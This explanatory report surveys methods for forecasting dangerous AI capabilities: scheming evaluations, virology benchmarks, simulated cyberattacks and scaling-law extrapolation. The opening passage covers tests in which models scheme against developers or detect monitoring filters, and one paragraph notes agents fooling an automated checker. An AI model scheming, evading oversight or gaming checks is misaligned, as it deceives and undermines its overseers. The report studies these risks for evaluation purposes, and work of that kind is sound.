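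Apollo Research then compared the results with a published index of general capability. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursor tests and 0.412 for the scheming tests. Squaring these figures shows that, in a linear model, general capability could account for about two thirds of the variation in the precursor results and one sixth in the scheming results. Only the precursor correlation was statistically significant, but the scheming correlation fell just short of the conventional cutoff, which is about 0.42 for 22 models. The precursor tests thus seem to have measured mostly general capability, and the scheming tests much less so.

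The most direct check was whether the precursor score could serve as an alarm for scheming. At every difficulty level, Apollo Research paired each of ten alert levels on the precursor tests with each of ten thresholds on the scheming tests. A model that scored below the alert level but above the scheming threshold counted as a miss. A good pair would support a guarantee such as "no model that averages only 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming".

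Some pairs had few misses, but often for nearly trivial reasons. One had a scheming threshold of 0.85, which presumably hardly any models reached. Many of the pairs that should have worked, those with an alert level at least as high as the scheming threshold, had misses. The precursor is the simpler skill, so a model that scores well on scheming should score at least as well on the precursor. Apollo Research also plotted false alarms, which it considered less serious, and judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

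Two other checks gave similar results. Models mostly scored higher on the precursors than on scheming in the easy and medium versions, as expected if the precursors come first, but this did not hold for the hard versions. Precursor scores also predicted scheming scores poorly in a linear model. Predictions were best between the easy versions, while the hard versions were useless or misleading. Even these results benefited from hindsight, because a real evaluator would not know in advance which subset of the target tests was most predictable.

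Apollo Research blames much of the failure on the design of its hard precursor tests. Passing these tests often depended on one unexpected insight, such as suspecting that a filter was altering the model's words. Filters almost never do this in ordinary use, so even very capable models did not check for it and scored zero. As proxies, these tests were harder than the real task.

The scheming tests measured partly what a model could do and partly what it was inclined to do. A capable model with no inclination to scheme would score high on the precursors and low on scheming, which would look like a false alarm. But this cannot easily explain the misses, in which a model schemed despite low precursor scores. Those suggest that the precursor tests were too hard or that the skills were less necessary than they seemed. Hints in the easy and medium scheming tests may also have contributed to the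 misses. They told the model to ask itself whether its goals matched those of its developers, which perhaps left it less self-reasoning to do.

Apollo Research describes the exercise as a research note, less rigorous than its published papers and based on a small set of tests, and says other precursor tests might do better. The exercise also compared different models rather than tracking changes over time, so it does not give a lead time. The result still weakens the case for precursor tests, because they are supposed to inform expensive decisions and an organisation that knew the subject well could not make them reliable on its first attempt.

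It mainly advises measuring the dangerous capability directly wherever possible, and building a precursor test only after trying that. It also recommends that other evaluators back-test their own tests, and calls for more research on predicting results. Open Philanthropy likewise prefers tests of specific dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, to tests of general precursors, such as programming. However, a direct test tends to detect a capability only once a model has it, unless partial success gives evaluators an earlier signal. In biology, directly testing the most dangerous capability would also require making something too dangerous to make.

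### Expert answers and novice hands

In biology, evaluators have relied heavily on questions about laboratory work, such as those in the well-known Virology Capabilities Test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, 172 of which require the model to interpret images. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. The test therefore measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not whether a model can help someone carry it out from beginning to end.

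Models do very well on troubleshooting tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists model scores on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and all of them are above the human average of 40%. A model first outperformed human experts on the UK AI Security Institute's own troubleshooting questions in mid-2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts.

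Even so, the choice of test matters a great deal. OpenAI also gave its models 108 questions about errors in common laboratory protocols (written instructions for experiments). Every model scored below 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates. Both tests are supposed to measure troubleshooting, but a developer that set its alert level at "better than a human expert" might have raised the alert after one test and not the other.

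*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelling the kind of work needed to produce a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The researchers chose these models partly because of their results on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the trial comes close to testing whether high scores on it predict practical help in the laboratory.

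Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The group with models was 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The interval is so wide that models could have cut a novice's chances of success to a quarter, made no difference, or more than doubled them. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and even that ratio of about 2.1 lies inside the interval. Because so few people in either group finished, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if access to models had doubled the odds of success.

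The trial is evidence against very large effects in this setting. If models had made novices five or ten times as likely to succeed, Hong and colleagues would almost certainly have seen it. The trial is much less informative about people with more training or more time, or about later models. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did not carry out the tasks as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

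There were signs of a smaller benefit. The group with models did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is probably a better guide than the headline result because it uses much more of the data, but its range includes no effect.

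Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations for the contrast with the test scores. First, experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer or think of a good follow-up. Second, the participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Around 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although most questions in the Virology Capabilities Test require one. Laboratory work also depends on manual skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

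The UK AI Security Institute's results are more worrying. Novices who used frontier models to write a plan for a virology experiment had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with novices who used only the internet. The institute also says that, in its internal studies, novices with access to a model can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for the one task with enough successes to check. The institute had not released the details of its laboratory studies when it published its report, so it is hard to say why the findings differ.

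The results on written plans are easier to reconcile with the trial. Models clearly help people know what to do, which is necessary for the work, but someone must still do it. If better-than-expert troubleshooting was an alert, models triggered it in mid-2024 on the institute's questions, about a year before the trial. The trial found no large benefit for novices in completing the work, so the lead time for novice misuse is probably longer than a year, or the alert was a false alarm. Nobody had stated how soon the capability should follow the alert, and the trial's wide uncertainty interval leaves some chance that models had already begun to give substantial help.

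## Partial success on the dangerous task and predictions for larger models

Evaluators who test a dangerous task directly can get an early warning if they record how close each model came to succeeding. A pass-or-fail score gives the same zero to a model that gets stuck at the first step and a model that makes a single mistake near the end. Developers can also use finer scores from small models to predict the results of larger ones.

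### How a pass-or-fail score hides progress

Researchers call an ability emergent when small models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the small ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes a well-known example, three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If a dangerous ability appeared this way, tests of the two smaller models would give little cause for alarm.

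Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps come mainly from the scoring. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is correct, so the product rule for chained steps applies to the digits. If the answer has three digits and an error in one doesn't affect the others, the model's chance of getting a single digit right is the cube root of its score, or about 22%, 43% and 93% for the three models. The first gain took roughly a doubling in size, while the second took a 13-fold increase. For each doubling, the chance rose by about 19 percentage points between the two smaller models and about 13 between the two larger ones, so the ability didn't suddenly take off when measured by digits.

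Schaeffer and colleagues derive the general case from a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Suppose the loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

loss per token = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative

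The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α). If an answer has L tokens and all of them must be right, the probability of a correct answer is roughly:

P(correct answer) = [exp(−(N/c)^α)]^L

For a long answer, this stays close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rises steeply, even though the loss falls smoothly throughout.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the sharp rises disappeared. They then returned to all-or-nothing scoring with more questions, and every model scored above chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the task. A test of 100 questions is too short to measure a success rate of 0.1%. The second result is more useful to an evaluator because it shows early progress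 in the score that people care about.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined claims of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Over 92% of the claimed cases appeared under two of its 39 scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. Google's LaMDA models, for example, showed jumps on multiple-choice questions that disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer.

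### Abilities that jump on smooth measures

Smoother scoring does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked how models performed during pretraining on two benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and C-Eval, a similar set in Chinese. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer all began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues likewise found that jumps on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, remained under a probability-based measure.

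The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists further tasks with jumps in performance, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. It also disputes a formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify emergence in BIG-Bench. The formula divides the total improvement by the median improvement from one model to the next. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total improvement is 85 points and the median is 10. The resulting score of 8.5 is too low to count as emergence under the formula, even though the largest model gained 70 points over the one before.

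More recent work has not settled the dispute. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports jumps in several continuous measures at once. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that training runs with different random seeds fall into separate clusters even on a continuous measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

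Early warning depends less on whether emergence is real than on whether evaluators can find a measure that improves before the pass rate does. Schaeffer and colleagues show that they often can, although their critics show that this isn't guaranteed. A smooth measure is also of limited use unless evaluators know how it relates to success. For addition, they can cube the chance of getting one digit right to get the chance of a correct answer, but nobody has such a formula for breaking into a network. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) similarly object in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that a smooth substitute does not explain the sudden rise in the score people care about.

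### Near misses and rare successes

The easiest fine-grained measure to obtain is the probability that a model assigns to a correct answer. Evaluators write out a solution, feed it to the model and record how likely the model would have been to produce each token. This gives a result even for a model that would never solve the task unaided. But as Hu and colleagues point out, a task usually has many valid solutions, and a model that is likely to succeed may still have a tiny chance of producing one particular text. The measure can also mislead on multiple-choice tests, because the probability of the right answer may rise while that of a wrong answer rises even more.

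Evaluators can avoid choosing a solution in advance by letting the model attempt the task many times. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, evaluators need this to be 5%, so:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, evaluators need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A short run of failures is weak evidence that a model can't do the task, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row.

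One success shows that the model can do the task, but gives little information about how often it succeeds. To estimate a success rate of 1 in 1,000 to within about a third, evaluators need around ten successes, which takes about 10,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues reduce the number of attempts with a method called PassUntil, in which the model attempts each question until it has succeeded r times. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r at only 1 or 2 and usually stop after 100,000 attempts if the model hasn't succeeded by then.

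If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and evaluators stop at the first success, their estimates will average about 7 in 1,000, because a few lucky early successes pull the average up. Estimating the rate as (r − 1)/(K − 1), where r is the number of successes and K is the number of attempts, removes this bias but requires at least two successes.

PassUntil also needs a checker that can mark thousands of attempts automatically and that a model can't fool. The agents in the Hugging Face incident showed that such a checker is hard to build. The method is also practical only when each attempt uses few tokens. A short piece of code may take a few hundred tokens, but one attempt at a long simulated attack can take 100 million, so 3,000 attempts would take 300 billion.

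For long tasks, evaluators can have an expert help the model and count how much help it needs. Suppose a model finishes a task only if an expert picks the best of the model's four suggestions at each of five difficult points. If only one of the four would have worked each time, the model picking at random would get all five right once in 1,024 (4^5) attempts. A single assisted attempt therefore gives a rough estimate of a success rate that would take about 3,000 unassisted attempts to detect.

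A choice among four options is worth two bits, so the expert supplied ten bits of help. If the next model needs only six bits, the implied success rate has risen from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 64. Both models would probably fail ten out of ten unassisted attempts, but the amount of help they needed would show that the second was much closer to succeeding. The estimate is rough, because a real model doesn't pick at random and an expert may steer it onto a route it would never have found. Written hints are even harder to measure in bits, because one good sentence can solve most of the problem.

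### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts how many steps a model completes in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

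Each model made only ten attempts, so the number of completed attacks is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better. If the two models were equally good, all three successes would still have come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The step count uses information from every attempt, and it shows that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through the attack, while a pass-or-fail score would have rated it the same as a model that couldn't complete the first step.

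The warning was short, however. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If evaluators had already chosen 16 steps as their alert level and had tested Opus 4.6 on the day of its release, they would have had less than ten weeks before the announcement. Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it, so the actual lead time was even shorter. AISI gave both averages in the same April report, so it is also unclear whether anyone received this warning. A developer that needs 300 days to prepare would have had to act on a much lower step count.

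Progress may have been so abrupt because a few hard steps near the middle stop most attempts, and a model that gets past them can often do the rest. The averages are consistent with this. The ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total, and the three complete attempts account for 96 of those. The seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. If this explanation is right, the average of 16 showed that models had reached the main obstacle, but not how soon one would get past it.

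AISI's shorter hacking challenges, which each test specific skills in isolation, gave an earlier signal. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them and became the first model to finish the 32-step attack. In hindsight, treating the first expert-level success as an alert would have given up to a year of warning, compared with less than ten weeks for the step count. This supports using precursor tests alongside milestones, though it is only one case and nobody had chosen the alert level beforehand.

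Milestones have another weakness when the steps come in a fixed order, because a model that gets stuck on one step is not tested on the later ones. AISI's second simulation includes an attack on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed the simulation in the April tests, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. An expert could have helped the model past that point so that AISI could test it on the industrial systems.

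AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the second simulation in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI has since run the same simulation on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights.

Finishing the simulation does not necessarily mean a model has crossed a capability threshold. The simulated networks have no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended companies once it has such access, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones. If a developer sets its threshold at well-defended networks, finishing the simulation may be a leading indicator, though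 nobody has yet measured its lead time.

### Predicting a larger model before training it

A developer that can predict a model's abilities from smaller models gets a warning before training begins. This is earlier, by at least the length of the training run, than an evaluator who counts steps and must wait for a new model to test. In 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* expressed the hope that researchers would find scaling laws for dangerous capabilities, so that developers could avoid building models with them. A scaling law is a formula that links a model's performance to quantities such as its size, its training data or its training computation.

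Scaling laws work well for loss in pretraining, but loss is an average over all kinds of text and says little directly about a particular task. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, therefore make their prediction in two stages. They first predict the model's loss on the correct answers to a task, using the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

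L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

They then convert this loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Researchers estimate the remaining constants from small models. The first formula describes how loss falls smoothly as models get larger, and the second describes how the task score stays flat at first and then rises steeply.

Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to predict the accuracy of two larger models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training all 16 took about 1% of the computation used for the two large models, and the largest of the 16 took about 0.5% of the computation used for the 13-billion-parameter model. On four of eight multiple-choice tasks, the predictions were within 2 percentage points for both large models. The average error over all eight tasks was about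 4 points. When they tried to predict accuracy from model size and the amount of training data in one step, the average error was over 30 points.

On two of the other tasks, both sets of school science questions, the method predicted lower accuracy than the large models achieved. The prediction for the harder set was about 17% below the true score. Such underestimates are dangerous because an evaluator relying on them could set the alert too late. Fluctuations in a small model's results near the end of training give some warning, since tasks with larger fluctuations also tended to have larger prediction errors.

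Bhagia and colleagues also chose a favourable question format. They compared the probability of each complete answer instead of asking the model to pick a letter such as A or B, because models can't pick letters reliably until they have several billion parameters. This is a sensible way to measure knowledge, but it avoided an ability that appears suddenly, and a developer cannot always avoid such abilities when testing a dangerous task.

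Hu and colleagues use PassUntil to fit the success rate itself. If the loss on every token of the answer falls towards zero at the same rate as models grow, multiplying the token probabilities gives:

success rate = exp(−cN^(−α))

Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

log(−log(success rate)) = log c − α log N

A developer can predict a larger model's success rate by extrapolating from the results of smaller ones. Hu and colleagues used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the performance of one with 2.4 billion. They tried fitting the average score on each task, and also fitting each question separately, partly using the loss. Their tasks included HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and they used two series of models trained on different data.

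| Task | Actual success rate | Predicted from averages | Predicted question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% (9% too high) | 5.99% (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% (21% too high) | 4.40% (3% too high) |
| Reasoning about dates | 0.35% | 0.38% (9% too high) | 0.35% (2% too high) |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.26% | 0.24% (9% too low) | 0.31% (19% too high) |

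The 0.05% error that Hu and colleagues give in their summary is the smallest of eight. The other predictions are still good for success rates that an ordinary test might record as zero. However, the prediction did not extend far beyond the models used in the fit. Hu and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to model size, so the 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times as much computation as the largest of those models.

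The method also failed on tasks where progress sped up. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model must learn an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, the success rate rose faster than the formula allows. The other three had too few measurements from the smallest models to tell. A developer who extended the straight line would have expected the ability to appear later than it did.

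Hu and colleagues first considered whether tasks with several steps could explain this. But they proved that if each step follows the formula, the hardest step eventually slows progress on the whole task relative to the line. They suggest instead that a model may have several internal ways of solving a problem, and that one that works badly in small models can improve faster than the others and take over in larger ones. This explanation fits the curves, though they admit that they tested it only superficially. If it is right, early progress may be a poor guide to later progress, because the two depend on different mechanisms.

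### Using other developers' models

Most evaluators can't afford to train their own series of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, use existing models instead. They collected the results of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and found that three underlying scores accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, which works like a measure of general ability, alone accounted for nearly 80%.

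Call a model's three scores S. Within one family, they rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation C:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more ability from the same computation. The relation between S and the error rate on a harder task is the same for all families:

log(error / (1 − error)) ≈ βS + α

Ruan and colleagues can therefore estimate β and α from many model families, which gives them far more points along the curve than a single family would. They usually fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and predicted the performance of 30 stronger ones, including on tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent. The curves were smooth, and the predictions were much more accurate than those based on training computation alone. They published their formulas in May 2024, checked them against 20 newer models that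 September, and reported that the predictions held.

"Observational Scaling Laws" similarly predicted GPT-4's results successfully on two collections of agent tasks from models that scored much lower, relying heavily on their programming ability. This is encouraging for people worried about hacking, since a developer could estimate a model's skill as an agent from cheap standard tests. But the calculation requires the strong model's own results on those tests. For a model that nobody has trained, a developer must first estimate these results from the planned amount of training computation, which adds error. The weaker models must also score at least slightly better than chance on the harder task.

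OpenAI has reported predictions for GPT-4 across a much larger gap in computation, which Snell and colleagues put at 1,000-fold and Hu and colleagues put at more than 10,000-fold. Snell and colleagues say these predictions concerned abilities that smaller models already showed. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not predict some other abilities.

### Making an ability appear early

Snell and colleagues study the harder case, in which every available model still performs at chance. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear earlier in pretraining, and that more examples make it appear earlier still. By varying the number of examples, they can measure this shift in small models and use it to estimate when the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

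They describe a model M by its pretraining loss L(M) and assume that performance stays flat until the loss falls to a point E, then rises in a straight line:

performance = A × max(E − L(M), 0) + B

B is the score at chance and A is the slope of the rise. Fine-tuning moves E to a higher loss, which a weaker model can reach. With D training examples, the point follows:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

After fitting k, α and C to many fine-tuned models, Snell and colleagues set D to the handful of examples they would put in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is their prediction of when the ability will appear in a model without fine-tuning.

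They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of models with published checkpoints (copies saved during training). They fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which showed almost no ability on the tasks, and compared the predictions with the performance of the 7-billion and 13-billion models. All four predictions were close to the true point. They then removed the most advanced checkpoints until the method failed, to find how far ahead it worked. The last column converts their results into time by assuming that a developer increases its training computation fourfold each year, an invented rate.

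| Task | How far ahead the prediction held, in computation | Lead time at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 12.6 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 11.8 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times | 7.2 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 5.6 months |

A year of warning would be enough for many of the preparations described earlier, but six months might not be. The two shorter predictions would not cover the fourfold increase in effective compute that Anthropic's policy allowed between tests. The figures are also best cases. On GSM8K, one prediction failed between two that succeeded, and Snell and colleagues counted from the earlier success.

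They also tried a harder set of programming problems, of which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost none. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so they could not check the prediction.

The main difficulty with dangerous capabilities is obtaining the examples. Evaluators would need hundreds of solutions to a dangerous task or to a proxy task, and fine-tuning on solutions to the dangerous task could itself produce a dangerous model. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators cannot train a model on examples of an attack that no human has discovered. Snell and colleagues expect that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills.

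### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

All these methods predict a model's abilities from its pretraining, or from the results of similar models. Developers now also improve models a great deal after pretraining, through reinforcement learning and by letting them reason at length before they answer. Neither changes the amount of computation used in pretraining, so a curve based only on that amount gives the same prediction with or without them.

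In AISI's tests, the newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack twice as often as the version tested a few weeks earlier. AISI does not explain what changed between them, but warns that a later version of the same model can change AISI's estimate of what frontier models can do. Models also completed more steps when AISI let them use more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. An alert level of 16 steps therefore means little unless evaluators also state the token budget.

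Developers can predict some of these gains. Ruan and colleagues studied chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They fitted separate curves to weak models' results with and without the technique, and could then predict how stronger models would do in each case. The benefit of reasoning grew as models became more capable, so a forecast that ignored it would have underestimated larger models by a growing margin. But they could fit the curve for chain-of-thought prompting only because the technique already existed. A developer that invents a better way to use run-time reasoning has to measure its effect before predicting how much it will help larger models.

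The effects of reinforcement learning may be harder to predict from small models, because it works by reinforcing successes. If a small model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, training may barely improve it. A larger model that succeeds once in 50 attempts provides many more successes to reinforce, so the same amount of training might make it reliable. The two models would look almost equally weak before this training and very different after it. This gives evaluators a further reason to measure rare successes. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 2% of the time could be one round of training away from usually succeeding.

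## Extrapolating capability trends over time

To forecast when models will reach a capability threshold, evaluators measure successive record-setting models on one scale, fit a line to the results by release date, and extend it to the threshold. Because this method compares finished models regardless of how developers made them, it captures gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning that forecasts from pretraining computation leave out. Evaluators don't need to know a developer's training plans, but they must assume that future models will improve at a rate they can estimate from past ones.

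### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known scale is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person, so the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model can run.

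METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take. The current set has 228 tasks, the shortest taking about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR records every attempt as a pass or a failure.

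METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When the task length t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The constant β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80% gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Those two values imply a β of about 0.82, which gives the model about a one in six chance of succeeding at a 20-hour task. That chance is an average over very different kinds of tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

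Time horizon estimates are less robust for the strongest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, but excluding METR's public tasks cut it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Counting all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes lowered the original estimate to nine hours, even though a model with those results would be strictly better. This happens because failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises its estimate for long tasks.

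The human times add further error. METR found that 80% of individual times were within a factor of about three of a task's estimated true length, and that the times for the longest tasks are probably overestimates. The choice of tasks alone often makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and METR considers it a larger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling decisions.

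### From a trend line to a date

METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, which corresponds to a constant doubling time d. The crossing date then follows from the same formula as the lead time, with the latest model in place of the alert level:

crossing date = latest model's release date + d × log2(threshold / latest model's horizon)

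Suppose a developer sets its capability threshold at a 50% horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, at 320 minutes. Reaching 160 hours would take 4.9 more doublings. METR gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the fit begins.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Time from Opus 4.5 to 160 hours | Crossing date |
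|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 964 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 642 days | August 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 435 days | February 2027 |

The choice of starting year moves the projected date by 17 months. Uncertainty about Opus 4.5's time horizon moves it less. METR's 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes gives dates from October 2026 to April 2027 on the fast trend, and from November 2027 to January 2029 on the slow trend.

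Forecasters use a bootstrap to produce an interval that reflects uncertainty in both the starting point and the rate. They draw random samples from the tasks and attempts, refit every model's horizon and the trend line for each sample, and record the date when the line crosses the threshold. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the dates form the interval. The interval accounts for how the line might differ with another set of tasks, but not for the possibility that the trend itself could change.

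A longer fitting window contains more models, which makes the slope less sensitive to any one of them. A shorter window is better if the way developers make progress has changed. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* says that METR's original report in March 2025 noted a possible speed-up, but based on only six models. The essay treats the faster trend as real but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers cannot keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly once it takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets. If so, extrapolating the faster trend would give dates that are too early, even though the trend fits recent data well.

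The choice of tasks also affects the slope of the trend. When METR replaced its earlier set of 170 tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR later corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of strong recent models. The correction lowered them by up to 20%, which would delay the crossing date by about four weeks on the fast trend and nine weeks on the slow one.

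### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons depend on one organisation's tasks. The research group Epoch AI instead combines dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It uses item response theory, a method that lets examiners compare students who took different tests. In its basic form, the method gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

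The constant a describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI fits the abilities and difficulties together to best reproduce all the scores. Not every model has to take every benchmark, so Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks when models master the old ones. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The frontier score rises in roughly a straight line, so dividing the remaining points by the annual rate gives an estimate of when it will cross a threshold. For a threshold of 170, the gap is 20 points from GPT-5, released in August 2025. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two rates: Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the score. The first rate gives January 2027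 and the second October 2026. The dates are close, but a threshold of 170 is harder to interpret than a threshold of a month of work, because the score doesn't correspond to any particular task.

### Testing whether the trend has changed slope

A curve that bends upwards will nearly always fit past results at least as well as a straight line, because it has more constants to adjust. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compares curves by how well they predict results that were not used to fit them. It fits eight candidate curves to the results of models released up to a given date and records the prediction errors over the following six months, then adds the next release and repeats. The candidates range from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

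Epoch AI also checks whether the choice of best-predicting curve depends on a few data points. It drops one observation at a time, or a block of neighbouring observations, and sees which curve then predicts best. It treats any curve that beats the original choice in at least 5% of these trials as a serious alternative.

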